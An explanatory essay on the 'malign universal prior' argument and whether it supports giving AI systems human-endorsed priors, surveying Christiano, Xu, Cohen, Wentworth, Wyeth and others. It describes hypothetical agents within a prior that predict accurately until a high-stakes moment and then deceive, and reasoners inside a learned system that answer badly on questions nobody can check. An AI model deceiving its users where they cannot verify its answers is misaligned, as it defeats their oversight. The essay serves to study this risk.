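# Does the malign universal prior give us a reason to prefer human priors?

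## Universal priors and human priors

A prior assigns probabilities to hypotheses, or to sequences of data, before anyone has seen the data. The universal prior, often called the Solomonoff prior after Ray Solomonoff, who described it in 1964, covers everything a computer program could output. It weights programs by length alone, giving shorter ones more weight. Many authors treat it as an ideal because a predictor with unlimited computing power that starts from it will eventually do well on any pattern a computer could generate.

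In 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued that the universal prior may be malign because programs containing agents with their own aims could control its predictions. In 2020 he argued for giving learning systems a prior closer to the one people endorse. Whether the first argument supports the second depends on how each kind of prior distributes probability and how much the data can correct.

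### Updating and bits

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) illustrates a prior with someone who passes an apartment block on the way to work and sees police cars and an ambulance outside. A break-in, a murder or a drug bust would explain the scene, but the passer-by does not find them equally likely. These initial plausibilities are the prior. When more evidence comes in, the passer-by can use Bayes' theorem to revise them, by multiplying the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability that the hypothesis gave to the new evidence, then rescaling the results so that they sum to one.

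Suppose a gambler knows that a coin is either fair or has heads on both sides, and initially considers the fair coin 1,024 times as likely. Heads has probability 1/2 if the coin is fair and 1 if it has two heads, so each head halves the odds in favour of the fair coin. After ten heads in a row, the two hypotheses are equally likely. After twenty, the two-headed coin is 1,024 times as likely as the fair one. To predict the next toss, the gambler averages the two hypotheses' predictions, weighted by their current probabilities. After ten heads, the chance of another head is 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1 = 3/4.

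Updating multiplies probabilities, and logarithms turn multiplication into addition. In base 2, the unit is the bit, and one bit is a factor of two. The two-headed hypothesis starts ten bits behind, because 1,024 is 2 to the power of 10, and it gains one bit with every head.

Bits also measure how well a forecaster did. A forecaster who gave probability q to the event that happened has a loss of log(1/q) bits. The loss is zero if the forecaster was certain of the event, one bit if q was 1/2, and ten bits if q was 1/1,024. The probabilities of successive events multiply, so the losses add up, and the total loss on a sequence is log(1/P), where P is the probability that the forecaster's prior gave to the whole sequence. If the coin does have two heads, the gambler's total loss can never go much above ten bits, however many times the coin is tossed, because the gambler gave the two-headed coin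 a probability of 1/1,025 at the start.

### A sum over programs

The gambler had two hypotheses. Solomonoff's prior has infinitely many, one for each program that runs on some fixed universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can emulate any other. This computer is the reference machine. It reads a program as a string of bits and writes its output as another string, one bit after the next, without ever going back to change what it has written. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, defines the probability of a string x as follows:

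P(x) = the sum of 2^(−ℓ(p)) over all minimal programs p whose output begins with x

Here ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. The sum includes only minimal programs to avoid double counting, so it leaves out a program if a shorter opening part of it already makes the machine print x. Equivalently, P(x) is the probability that the machine's output begins with x when fair coin tosses determine the bits of its program, since any particular 20-bit program comes up with probability 2^(−20).

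A long row of zeros is probable under this prior, because a very short program prints zeros for ever. A row of a thousand patternless bits is improbable, because a program that prints them has to contain them in some form. To predict what follows x, one compares P(x0) with P(x1). (The two can add up to less than P(x), since some programs print x and then fall silent. Many authors rescale to make up the difference.)

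Leike's thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes Solomonoff's construction as combining Ockham's razor, which favours simple explanations, with Epicurus' principle of keeping every explanation that is still possible. Some preference for short programs is hard to avoid. At most a thousand programs can each have a probability of 1/1,000 or higher, so any prior over infinitely many programs must give nearly all of them very little probability. Solomonoff added the exact rate, with a program's probability halving for each extra bit of length.

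### What universality guarantees

The prior earns its name from a precise property. For every computable prior Q there is a constant c, greater than zero, such that

P(x) ≥ c · Q(x) for every string x.

The constant may depend on Q but not on x. It exists because some machine turns random bits into outputs with exactly the probabilities in Q, and the reference machine can emulate that machine after reading a k-bit prefix that describes it. A random program starts with this prefix with probability 2^(−k), and when it does, its outputs have the probabilities in Q. So P(x) is at least 2^(−k) · Q(x), and c can be 2^(−k).

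Taking logarithms of both sides and changing the sign gives

log(1/P(x)) ≤ log(1/Q(x)) + log(1/c).

The left side is the total loss of the universal predictor on x, and log(1/Q(x)) is the total loss of Q. The universal predictor therefore loses at most log(1/c) = k bits more than Q on a string of any length. If k is 10,000 for an excellent weather model, the universal predictor loses at most 10,000 bits more than that model over the entire history of the weather. Over a billion observations, that averages at most a hundred-thousandth of a bit per observation.

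For a deterministic sequence, Leike turns the bound into a limit on the number of mistakes. When the predictor rates the wrong symbol most likely, it gives the true symbol a probability of at most 1/2, so each mistake adds at least one bit to its loss. The total loss is at most log(1/c) bits, so the predictor can make at most log(1/c) mistakes, however long the sequence is.

This result strongly limits the total loss, but it barely constrains the loss on any one prediction. The predictor could incur all 10,000 bits in a single step by giving a probability of 2^(−10,000) to the event that then occurs. Even if the universal predictor has done exactly as well as Q up to now, the bound permits the full k bits of loss on the next observation. This matters a great deal if one prediction among the billion has far higher stakes than the rest.

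Leike describes the convergence as both fast and slow. The errors are few in total, but on a computable sequence, the gap between 1 and the probability that the universal prior assigns to the true next symbol shrinks more slowly than any computable function. Part of the reason is that, for any program that generates the sequence, other programs produce the same output up to some easily described moment and then diverge. Describing that moment takes only a few extra bits, and there are easily described moments arbitrarily far in the future.

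### The reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, and so does the prior. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, asks what to expect after ten zeros. In Python, the program that prints zeros for ever is shorter than the program that prints ten zeros and then ones for ever, so a prior built on Python favours another zero. But someone could design an equally universal language in which "ten zeros, then ones" is a basic instruction, and a prior built on that language favours a one. Neth calls machines that use such languages "gruesome", after Nelson Goodman's invented colour grue, which applies to things that are green and already observed, or blue and not yet observed.

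The standard defense of the universal prior is that any universal machine can emulate any other after a fixed prefix, so the priors of two machines differ by at most a constant factor, and enough data will make the difference negligible. With little data, though, the constant can determine the predictions. *LT^2C^2* (2013), a proposal for a "language of thought" in which the complexity of short sequences is computable, points out that for any sequence there is some machine on which it has minimal complexity. According to *Universal Learning Theory* (2011), predictions can be arbitrary for sequences shorter than a typical compiler, the program that translates one language into another. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007), which mostly defends the approach, lists the dependence on the machine among its drawbacks. Leike likewise notes that even a terrible machine succeeds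 in the limit, but the constant can be too large for any finite-time guarantee that holds across machines.

Averaging over all universal machines does not remove the arbitrary choice of machine. Young proves that a weighted mixture of their universal priors is itself the universal prior of some machine, so the arbitrary choice becomes a choice of weights.

### Neth's dilemma

The universal prior is also uncomputable. Calculating P(x) exactly would require knowing which programs will eventually print x. Some programs run forever without printing anything more, and no general method can identify them. We can approximate P(x) from below by running more and more programs for longer and longer and adding the weight of each one that prints x. The sum approaches the true value, but we can't know how much is missing.

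Defenders of the universal prior answer the objection that the reference machine is arbitrary by saying that all universal priors converge. When critics object that nobody can compute the prior, defenders reply that one can use a computable approximation. Neth argues that these two replies are incompatible.

The argument relies on a construction that Hilary Putnam published in 1963. For any computable prior p, we can build a sequence one bit at a time by choosing the bit that p rates less likely, or either bit if they tie. Since p is computable, so is the sequence. But p gives each bit a probability of at most 1/2 given the bits before it, so it gives the first n bits a probability of at most 2^(−n) and the infinite sequence a probability of zero. Every computable prior therefore rules out some computable sequence. The universal prior gives every computable sequence a positive probability,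 which is why universal priors based on different machines must converge.

A second computable prior may well give positive probability to the sequence that p rules out. The two then disagree about what is possible, so the convergence theorem no longer applies to them. Neth also cites a 2018 theorem by Nielsen and Stewart that if p allows for something the other prior excludes, p must give positive probability to shared evidence driving the two towards complete disagreement. Priors that somebody can use are therefore not guaranteed to converge.

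A defender could say that the uncomputable prior is a reasoner's real prior and the approximation is only a tool for estimating it. Neth doubts that a physical agent can have an uncomputable prior, since it seems that such an agent can only represent and act on a computable one. A defender could also allow only approximations that agree about which sequences are impossible. This restores convergence, but it excludes some computable sequences before any evidence has come in, which the universal prior was supposed to avoid.

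The dilemma only removes a guarantee. Two sensible approximations might still agree on all the data that anyone will ever see. But the dilemma does change how the universal prior compares with human priors, because any prior that a system can actually run makes substantive assumptions about the world. The choice is therefore between two sets of assumptions, rather than between a neutral default and a parochial departure from it.

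### Three senses of "human prior"

People use "human prior" for three things that can differ even in the case of the coin. A woman who has just seen five heads in a row says that the chance of a sixth is one half, which is her reported probability. But she may bet on tails at poor odds, as gamblers do when they feel that tails is due, and a psychologist would infer from her behaviour a bias in how she expects sequences to continue. If she had time to think it over, she would disown the bias, and she might give up the one half too, since five heads are five bits of evidence for a two-headed coin over a fair one. The probability she would settle on after this thinking is the one she endorses on reflection.

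Reports are easy to collect, but people have no probability in mind for most hypotheses, and the probabilities they give often contradict each other. Biases inferred from behaviour cover more hypotheses, but they include mistakes people would like to avoid. Endorsed probabilities are the obvious choice for a machine to imitate, but nobody can observe them.

Christiano means the endorsed probabilities, which he calls inaccessible. Information is accessible, in his sense, if people can check it or if the simplest model that supplies the checkable facts also supplies this information. What Alice will say next is accessible because people can wait and hear it, but what she is thinking may not be, even if a model of her uses her thoughts to predict her words. An endorsed prior presents the same problem, because researchers can record what people say and do but cannot compare it with the conclusions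 those people would reach after ideal reflection. Different people might also reach different conclusions. Anyone who proposes using a human prior therefore has to treat reports or behaviour as evidence of the endorsed prior, and that evidence may be misleading.

If a person's endorsed predictions follow some computable rule, the universal prior contains that rule with a penalty of k bits, where k is the length of the shortest program that computes it. With endless data, the penalty would hardly matter. The disagreement between the two kinds of prior is about which hypotheses should have more weight when data are finite and have not yet distinguished between them.

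A malign hypothesis is one whose predictions an agent chooses in order to influence whoever relies on them. Mark Xu, in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, argues that simple programs of this kind could hold a non-trivial share of the universal prior. They compete with the intended hypothesis, which directly describes the real source of the data. By Bayes' theorem, the malign hypothesis's lead over the intended one, in bits, is its lead under the prior plus whatever it has gained by predicting better. If both have predicted equally well, the data favor neither, so only the prior can keep the malign hypothesis less probable. Comparing universal and human priors therefore requires asking where a malign hypothesis could gain weight under each, and what would stop it.

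## A camera feed predicted with the universal prior

Christiano's 2016 argument is set in 2020, when engineers have built a camera for an AI system. They condition the universal prior on the long string of bits the camera produces, so that only programs whose output begins with this string keep any weight. They use the resulting predictions to make economically important decisions. Christiano sets no limit on how long a program may run. He argues that most of the remaining weight probably belongs to programs in which agents choose the predictions.

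### From a simple universe to a false prediction

The intended hypothesis is a program that simulates our universe and prints what the camera records. The laws of physics may take few bits to write down, but the program also needs a pointer to the camera's data within the simulation. The pointer has to pick out one device on one planet at one period and specify how light on its sensor becomes numbers in a file. Fundamental physics doesn't include the concept of a sensor, so Christiano expects the pointer to be fairly long.

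A competing program simulates another universe with very simple laws. Christiano guesses that Turing machines with only two to four states can run rich physics. If such a universe is hospitable and lasts long enough, consequentialists (agents who act to bring about outcomes they prefer) will probably evolve somewhere in it and spread. The program doesn't describe them, because they arise from the laws. Besides the laws, it only has to specify which part of the universe it reads, perhaps a single cell of a grid sampled at regular intervals.

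Suppose these inhabitants work out their own physics and notice that a very short program would generate their universe. They can infer that the universal prior gives weight to whatever such programs print. If somebody elsewhere makes decisions with that prior, the inhabitants could influence them by controlling the printed bits. They look for the places in their universe that a short program would be most likely to read, and take control of some of them. They simulate other civilisations to learn who uses the universal prior and for what. Then they write out the data that such a user will see, here the bits from the camera. The evidence does not count against their program while these predictions are correct, so they predict correctly until a moment that matters to them and then write something false.

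If the malign programs are together 1,000 times as probable as the intended hypothesis at that moment, the engineers' predictor gives the false continuation a probability of 99.9 per cent. The next bits from the camera will refute the malign programs, but by then the engineers may have acted.

Xu argues that a program can predict well for N bits and then deviate without extra code to specify N, because the inhabitants plan the switch and the program generates their plan along with everything else they do.

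A civilisation loses little weight in the prior even if it is unlikely to carry out the plan. A probability of 1/1,000 is equivalent to making its program about ten bits longer. The inhabitants could also hold a lottery and act in only one case out of a hundred, which is equivalent to adding less than seven bits. Christiano points out that halving a 1,000-fold lead only reduces the malign share from 99.9 to 99.8 per cent, so inhabitants with a large lead can give up much of it with little effect on their share.

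### A ledger in bits

Wei Dai, who has written widely on decision theory, broke the comparison down into parts in a comment that Cole Wyeth (2025) quotes in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*. Wyeth calls the universe with the camera Predictoria and the one with the consequentialists Adversaria. Let K(a | b) be the length of the shortest description of a for a machine that already has b. The program for the real camera then has a length of about

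K(laws) + K(start of Predictoria | laws) + K(pointer to the camera | laws and start),

and a program that reads from a simulated copy of the camera has a length of about

K(laws) + K(start of Adversaria | laws) + K(pointer to the copy | laws and start).

Dai assumes for simplicity that both universes have the same laws, so the first terms cancel. Adversaria's computers and its inhabitants' schemes add nothing to the length of its program, since they develop from the starting conditions. He concludes that the two programs are nearly the same length.

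Dai also supposes that Adversaria runs a trillion simulations, or about 2 to the power of 40. This doesn't by itself give the malign side a 40-bit advantage, because a program that reads from one of the copies needs about 40 bits to specify which one. A trillion programs that are each 40 bits longer have the same total weight as one program without the extra bits. In the discussion under his post, Wyeth accordingly denies that a trillion simulations multiply the malign side's weight by a trillion. Extra copies help only if they fill more of the locations that a short program can specify.

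Christiano's version does not need a full copy of our planet, because the inhabitants can compute the data by any method and write it wherever a program might read it. The entries are as follows.

| Item | Intended hypothesis | Malign hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Universe | Laws and start of Predictoria | Laws and start of Adversaria |
| Reading the output | C: pointer to this camera | R: pointer to a place the inhabitants can control |
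| Willingness | None | D: log(1/probability that they carry out the plan) |
| Finding the channel | None | G: log(1/probability that they write where the program reads) |
| Choosing the target | Included in C | T: log(1/share of their bets placed on this camera) |

If the two universes take about the same number of bits to specify, the malign hypothesis has more prior weight whenever C is greater than R + D + G + T. With invented values of 150 bits for C, 50 for R, 10 for D, 20 for G and 30 for T, it would have a 40-bit advantage.

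C is the number of bits needed to single out our camera from everything a program could read in Predictoria, including the insides of stars, while T is the number needed to single it out from only the data streams worth influencing. Christiano remarks that a robot's camera is no simpler than any other place on Earth, only more important. If one stream in a quadrillion is worth influencing, inhabitants who bet only on those streams save log(10^15), or about 50 bits, which is the anthropic update. They can save more bits by ignoring every user whose reference machine makes Adversaria's program long, since they could not influence that user anyway.

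Christiano adds an argument that nobody can outbid such a bettor on average. Let q be the distribution of the data streams that reach important decisions, weighted by importance, and let r be any other distribution. If x is a stream drawn from q, then

the average of log(q(x)/r(x)) is at least zero.

So if the inhabitants reproduce q, their program predicts at least as well as any single rival r, on average over the places where important decisions depend on the prior. For a particular camera, the intended hypothesis still predicts better than q at first, because q spreads its probability over many streams until the data show which one this is. T in the table is the number of bits q loses this way.

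### Xu's guesses

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* puts rough numbers on some of these entries. Xu starts with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules. A program for it can be as short as 6, 32, 39 or 96 bytes, depending on the language. Xu takes the smallest figure, because a universe's inhabitants can concentrate on users whose language suits that universe. He adds eight bytes for a starting pattern in an eight-by-eight square and two for a rule that reads one cell at long intervals. The total is 16 bytes, which he widens to a range of 10 to 1,000. He does not know of a pattern that leads to intelligent life, so the eight bytes are his guess at how much information one would need.

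Xu compares this with the information in the observations before an important decision, such as the fact that someone is using the universal prior with a particular reference machine. He guesses that this comes to about a million bytes, though he concedes that he may be reasoning in the wrong order. He infers that the surviving programs are at least that long, and so easily long enough to describe inhabitants who care about this decision. But if physics is simple, a program made up of laws, starting conditions and a pointer may reproduce most of the data in far fewer than a million bytes. Any truly random data add the same length to the program under every hypothesis.

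For the anthropic update, Xu guesses that somewhere between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a reference machine that favours their inhabitants. Ignoring the others gains the inhabitants 20 to 30 bits. He also guesses that one decision in 1,000 is important, which gives them another ten. The total of 30 to 40 bits would be decisive if everything else were equal. However, his range for specifying a universe of consequentialists is 80 to 8,000 bits. The intended hypothesis also has to specify a universe that supports life, so many of these bits may cancel. But if Adversaria's laws and initial conditions take 50 bits more to specify than Predictoria's, that difference would outweigh the whole update.

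A reviewer commenting on Xu's post doubted the argument because it depends on two numbers nobody had worked out: how many programs below a given length contain universes full of consequentialists, and how many contain people who make decisions with the universal prior. The reviewer would have welcomed even an attempt at an estimate.

These lengths also depend on the reference machine. *The Wrong Razor* (2026), a conference paper, reports that for any finite set of hypotheses, every prior that gives each of them nonzero probability is within a factor of two of a prior based on description length in some code. One such code gives a hypothesis with probability p a codeword of log(1/p) bits, rounded up. So the malign hypothesis is shorter than the intended one in some codes and longer in others. Xu's inhabitants would look for users whose code makes the malign hypothesis shorter, so the arbitrary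 choice of machine may not be neutral between the two hypotheses. Xu therefore describes the argument as closer to an existence claim, because for a given user it requires only one universe that is simple enough and has sufficiently interested inhabitants.

### Whether the inhabitants can find the output

Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher, objected that the inhabitants could never find out how their universe produces output. He pictured a Turing machine that simulates the universe on its work tapes and writes its predictions on a separate output tape. The machine never reads the output tape, so what it writes there can't affect the inhabitants, and no experiment they run can reveal the rule for what the machine writes. For every machine that writes a 1 in some situation, an equally probable machine writes a 0. In Cohen's example, a machine with ten states has 80 output instructions,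 each of which can be to write 0, write 1 or do nothing. That gives 3^80 possible rules, or about 127 bits of uncertainty.

Cohen therefore saw no reason for the inhabitants to think that a special-looking place in their universe was a likely channel. If they thought they existed only because their output had matched somebody's data so far, they would also have reason not to tamper with that output, since one false bit could end the simulation.

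Christiano replied that the people who built the camera did not know the output rule either. If swapping 0 and 1 halves the inhabitants' chances, it halves the weight of the intended hypothesis too. The inhabitants also live in every machine that has their work tapes, whatever its output rule. They can write the same message in many places and forms, and some of those machines will print it. The outcome therefore depends on whether the rules that read something the inhabitants can control have more total weight than the rules that read this one camera.

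Christiano thought they had far more. If our physics were the Game of Life, the data on a hard drive would be an irregular pattern spread over an enormous number of cells. A sophisticated civilisation could instead write the data into the successive states of one cell, or encode it in the highest-energy events in the universe. He considered it only a small disadvantage that the inhabitants live later than the camera's builders, in a larger universe with more going on.

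Cohen then conceded that they would have some influence, because writing a 1,000-bit string somewhere makes the output slightly more likely to contain it. He turned to a different competitor, a program that could make the anthropic update directly by searching simulated worlds for data streams that matter to decision-makers and printing them with suitable weights. Such a program contains no agent with an agenda. It also has to single out our camera from the same set of streams, so T appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels.

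Cohen gave rough estimates in bits for the rest. He allowed 18 for consequentialists to emerge, 18 for their machine not to have started its output yet, 40 for them to guess a channel correctly, 15 for them to decide to print the important streams, and 5 for them to decide to deviate. These total 96 bits, compared with 30 for the direct program. On these figures, the malign hypothesis is 66 bits behind and has practically no influence. Cohen was very unsure of the estimates. His range for guessing the channel was 18 to 150 bits, and he later lowered his estimate for it from 40 to 25.

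Christiano thought the last two items implied that only one civilisation in a million would try to influence predictors, which he found surprisingly low but not indefensible. He also proposed a shorter program for the malign side, one that scans possible worlds for patterns that someone seems to have engineered as a message. He expected this to take fewer bits than scanning for important decisions. Cohen's first impression was that the two searches were within 8 to 15 bits of each other. Although the exchange had begun with a claim of impossibility, the disagreement that remained at the end was over a few dozen bits, which neither man could calculate.

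### Users of an uncomputable prior

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist raised a different problem in 2024. The universal prior is uncomputable, so no computable universe contains anyone who uses it exactly, and the inhabitants of such a universe can only simulate people who use some approximation. They influence the exact prior because their own program has weight in it, but they cannot study its users. They can study the users of an approximation, but it is unclear whether their program has any weight in that approximation.

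Nostalgebraist gave two reasons to think it has little. A useful approximation must return answers in reasonable time, so it will probably favour fast programs, and a program that simulates an entire universe before printing its first bit is extremely slow. The inhabitants would also have to simulate a world whose predictor is running a simulation of them. That inner copy always lags behind them, because simulating the rest of the world also takes computation. The inhabitants may therefore see the predictor reading output from their own distant past.

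Defenders replied that the inhabitants do not need an exact simulation. An expert on a panel of ten can often guess how a government will choose between the panel's recommendations without building a replica of it. Chess programs search a few moves ahead and estimate the rest of the game roughly, even though each player is reasoning about the other. Christiano had already told Cohen that he had in mind systems that reason abstractly about what the universal prior contains and act on their conclusions, rather than anyone running all the programs.

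Nostalgebraist answered with an analogy from physics, where a small term in an equation can change a whole system's behaviour. Air has very little viscosity, but a theory that sets it to zero leaves out the thin layer of slow air around a wing and gets the forces on the wing wrong. An approximation that contains simulated users with cruder approximations, which in turn contain users with even cruder ones, might differ from the ideal in the same way. Nobody in the discussion had a model that could settle this, and one participant who defended Christiano's argument thought only that the approximation was probably harmless.

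If Neth is right that real systems can use only computable approximations, the exact prior's malignity matters in practice only to the extent that it carries over to an approximation somebody runs or affects someone who reasons about the exact prior. Christiano similarly accepted that the malign hypothesis loses weight if few agents reason in a way that links the inhabitants' behaviour to the user's predictions, and that the argument fails if none do.

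Even if people did use the universal prior, the inhabitants of simple universes might gain nothing from corrupting it. Nostalgebraist noted that they too would like a reliable way to work out which universe they are in. If they all reason alike, deciding to deceive others amounts to deciding to be deceived, so they might all refrain. Xu describes another possibility, in which everyone distrusts the universal prior, so nobody uses it or has a reason to manipulate it. He points out that if the inhabitants of even one universe missed the danger and used the prior, others would again have a reason to manipulate it.

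### Enough data, and decisions without feedback

The alignment researcher John Wentworth argued, in a review of Xu's post, that enough data will remove the malign hypotheses. Leike's thesis contains a strong form of the theorem Wentworth relies on, showing that the universal prior "merges strongly" with every computable measure (probability distribution over infinite sequences). This means that after enough observations drawn from such a measure, the predictor gives nearly the correct probability to every event in the entire future, not only to the next bit.

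We can see why when the sequence is deterministic. Every program that departs from the true sequence first does so at some particular observation. The weights of all programs add up to at most one, so the total weight of the programs that first depart after observation n shrinks towards zero as n grows. The intended hypothesis keeps its weight. A civilisation may wait a very long time before it deviates, but for a large enough n, all those still waiting together have a negligible share of the remaining weight.

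The theorem gives no way to calculate how large n must be. Wentworth accepted this and also described a case in which the guarantee fails altogether. The guarantee applies when the true source of the data is computable. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a framework for learning among several agents, states the same condition. A world that contains an exact universal predictor and reacts to its predictions is not computable. For instance, someone could use a second copy of the predictor to work out what the first will predict, then make the opposite happen. Wentworth concluded that malignity depends on how the predictor is connected to its surroundings. He expected that a general solution for predictors that are part of the world they predict would also solve the malignity problem.

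Christiano replied that malign agents could still do harm if the user gets no feedback on some important decisions and the agents can recognise which ones. They would then predict correctly except where the user cannot check. For example, a user might ask which of two designs is safer when nobody will ever build the rejected one. No amount of data about checkable questions rules out a program that differs from the intended hypothesis only on questions like this.

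Wentworth agreed that feedback was a better way to frame the issue. He thought the user must be able to tell which answer is right in every class of cases that an agent in a hypothesis could recognise, and can then train the predictor on such cases before relying on it. Christiano added that the user must also find those cases in time, since the first bad decision could be a catastrophe. He did not think the malignity of the universal prior mattered where people can check all their important decisions and recover from mistakes, and he thought it unlikely to be very important in realistic cases. The difficulty arises when a predictor is much weaker than the agents inside its hypotheses, which he saw other reasons to avoid.

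Commenters on Wyeth's post had a similar disagreement about predictors that consider only programs below some fixed length and running time. One noted that such a predictor is computable and has a similar bound on its total loss. Another replied that agents who usually predict well can stay within the bound and still choose when to make a few damaging errors. The second commenter suggested paying about $400 for a post explaining how prediction bounds could rule such agents out.

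### Wyeth's obstacles

Wyeth had long rejected Christiano's argument. He assumed that reasoning with the universal prior was correct, so that if the prior gave weight to simulators, people should too (whether that belief would be an error is a separate dispute). He changed his mind in part after conversations at a conference on agent foundations, the study of idealised reasoners. He was persuaded by the point that a predictor based on the universal prior is a Cartesian reasoner, one whose hypotheses are about its own stream of observations and not about a world that contains it. It does not expect to be running on a computer. From its point of view, its observations could just as well have come from a dust cloud, so it takes extra bits to explain that they come from a robot's sensor.

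Simulators interested only in decision-makers would explain part of that surprise. Wyeth reduces the question to whether Adversaria's laws of physics take more bits than a pointer to one particular predictor in Predictoria. He leaves the question open but doubts that the laws could take many more. Intelligence pervades Adversaria, so a program that already contains its laws can describe an intelligent observer in few bits, which also shortens the pointer.

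Even so, the argument depends on several conditions. Adversaria must be simple, and intelligent life must evolve there without special instructions, since a program that described intelligence outright could use that description to point to the predictor directly. Life probably has to appear fairly early, because specifying a very late time may take many bits. Xu is less worried about this, as some enormous numbers have short descriptions. Commenters on Christiano's argument suggest that the program could instead start reading when it finds a short pattern that nature is unlikely to produce, which would give the inhabitants as much time as they need.

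The inhabitants must also care a great deal about influencing universes they can never visit, which Wyeth suspects is a philosophical mistake, and they need enough computing power to run the simulations. Xu assumes they need roughly the same amount of computation however many targets they have, but he admits that they would need more if good predictions depended on exact historical details.

Finally, they may have to coordinate with rivals who want to push the same decision in other directions. Xu doubts that these efforts would cancel out. Because weight falls exponentially with program length, one simple universe may dominate a given decision. If 100 universes had equal influence, the inhabitants of each could act with a probability of 1 per cent, for the same expected share of the resources at stake. Wyeth is less confident that the inhabitants could arrange this, because those in computable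 universes may have trouble reasoning about one another.

Wyeth adds that Predictoria should be computable and preferably simple, because otherwise Adversaria would need far more simulations to include it. Wyeth also requires that someone in Predictoria be able to reason about Adversaria, at least approximately.

Another reason to doubt the malign hypothesis is that the predictor should eventually learn that nobody is interfering. Adversaria would have to intervene at moments with short descriptions, and there are fewer than 2^(k+1) descriptions of k bits or fewer, so such moments become rarer as history goes on. But description length grows very slowly with time, and Wyeth grants that the fear of interference could last for many years, especially around important events. He finds no obvious logical flaw in the argument, and he guesses that the universal prior is probably not malign in practice.

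The debate has moved little since then. GreaterWrong's index of posts, *Malign Prior Arguments*, was last edited in February 2026 and lists nothing newer than Wyeth's. David Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, had already suggested that the details of Solomonoff induction are not essential and that a more general argument could replace them. The danger would then depend less on one uncomputable prior, but the ledger's missing entries would still need to be filled in.

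Nobody has calculated C or R for any reference machine, and estimates of D, G and T rest on intuition. Malign programs could dominate an important prediction, but nobody has proved that they would, and none of the objections rules it out. Anyone who prefers a human prior for this reason is therefore guarding against a risk of unknown size.

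## A clumsy programming language, and why a better prior should help

Christiano's 2020 argument for better priors, which does not depend on other universes, starts with a programming language in which a programmer has to type every character ten times before a program will do anything non-trivial. The language can still express any computation, so a prior built on it is still universal. But that prior gives long programs far less weight than one built on an ordinary language would.

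Suppose a program takes n characters in an ordinary language, and so 10n in the clumsy one. Instead of writing it out, the programmer could first write an interpreter, which is a program that runs programs written in another language, and then add the original n characters unchanged. An interpreter of c characters takes 10c in the clumsy language, so the total is 10c + n. This is shorter than 10n whenever

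n > 10c/9.

If the interpreter has 300 characters, using it shortens the total for any program longer than about 333 characters. A program of 1,000 characters would take 10,000 when written out directly and 4,000 with the interpreter. Even at one bit per character, the version with the interpreter has 2^6,000 times as much weight. So when the data are complicated, most of the weight will go to programs that first switch to a better language.

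In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Xu describes a variant of Python called python^10. It replaces each run of ten identical letters or digits with a single copy, deletes all other letters and digits, and runs the result as ordinary Python. But it leaves text inside quotation marks alone, and Python has a command, exec, that runs quoted text as a program. A programmer can therefore type exec with each letter repeated ten times, then put ordinary Python in quotation marks. For a program that only prints "Hello, world!", this saves one character (66 instead of 67), but every further letter of code saves another nine. Xu points out that if python^10 had a security feature that Python lacked, the shortest programs would not have it, because they would use exec to run ordinary Python.

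Christiano distinguishes two ways a belief about the world can have weight in a universal prior. One is through a direct model, a simple program that computes the belief's predictions. The other is through an indirect model, a program that runs some other prior in which the belief has weight. He doesn't think there is a sharp line between them.

The proof that a prior is universal already relies on indirect models, since the predictor does about as well as a computable rival by running it. The user may then get the rival's predictions.

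### From interpreters to reasoners

Christiano thinks a decent programming language would still have the problem, because drawing a random program is not a very good way to choose hypotheses. Even someone who knew nothing about their particular world could improve on it by thinking.

Christiano's simplest example is "I think, therefore I am". People consider only hypotheses that explain why they exist and under which their actions matter. Almost all programs fail this test, and discarding them leaves more probability for the rest. If the programs that pass had only one part in 2^40 of the original weight, each would become 2^40 times as probable, a gain of 40 bits. Christiano believes a reasoner could also work out which kinds of description are likely to be true, instead of accepting those that happen to be short in some arbitrary language. He admits that this advantage is harder to state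 precisely.

A program that runs such a reasoner benefits from the reasoner's better prior, but it has to describe the reasoner. Let d be the length of the direct model in bits, let a be the length of a program for the reasoner, and let m be log(1/p), where p is the probability that the reasoner's prior gives to the direct model's account of the data. The indirect model has more weight when

a + m < d, or equivalently a < d − m.

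Christiano states the condition more loosely, saying the indirect model is likely to win if the reasoner is simple compared with how improbable the data are under the original prior. That isn't quite enough, because if the direct model takes 10,000 bits and the reasoner takes 100, the indirect model still loses unless the reasoner's prior saves more than 100 of those 10,000 bits.

The clumsy language also makes the indirect route look more inevitable than it is when a reasoner takes the interpreter's place. An interpreter saves nine characters for every character of the original program, so the indirect route is shorter once the program is long enough. Discarding hypotheses without observers saves only a fixed number of bits, however long the data stream is. If it saves 40 bits and the reasoner takes 60 to describe, the indirect model will always be 20 bits longer than the direct one.

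Savings could keep growing if the original prior were bad at learning each new topic. Christiano suspects that this describes neural networks, the layered models behind most modern AI. He argues that fitting a network implicitly uses a wrong prior, so networks need more data than they should and generalise in ways people would not endorse. A more efficient learner inside the network could then gain a little on every topic, but training would have to find it first, and training only tests the models its search reaches.

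Christiano's argument as a whole has eight steps:

1. A universal prior gives weight to every program that reproduces the data, including programs that run a reasoner with its own prior.
2. A capable reasoner can improve on drawing a random program just by thinking, before it sees any data.
3. For realistic data, describing the reasoner costs fewer bits than its better prior saves.
4. So reasoners inside the universal prior end up making most of its predictions.
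5. The simplest reasoners that predict well pursue goals, and these goals may give them no reason to answer well when nobody can check.
6. So the system may give bad or dangerous answers to questions that nobody can check.
7. If no reasoner had a predictably better prior than the system's own, describing one would cost bits and save none.
8. So the system's builders should give it a prior that good.

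Steps 4, 6 and 8 are conclusions. Christiano supports the saving in step 3 with his 2016 argument, in which the reasoners take few bits to specify because they evolve in a universe with short laws. But step 3 can be true without such a universe, as long as some short program produces a good reasoner.

### Inductors inside a time limit

The universal prior doesn't limit how long a program can run, but every real system does. Two commenters on Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* disagreed about whether a time limit would exclude reasoners.

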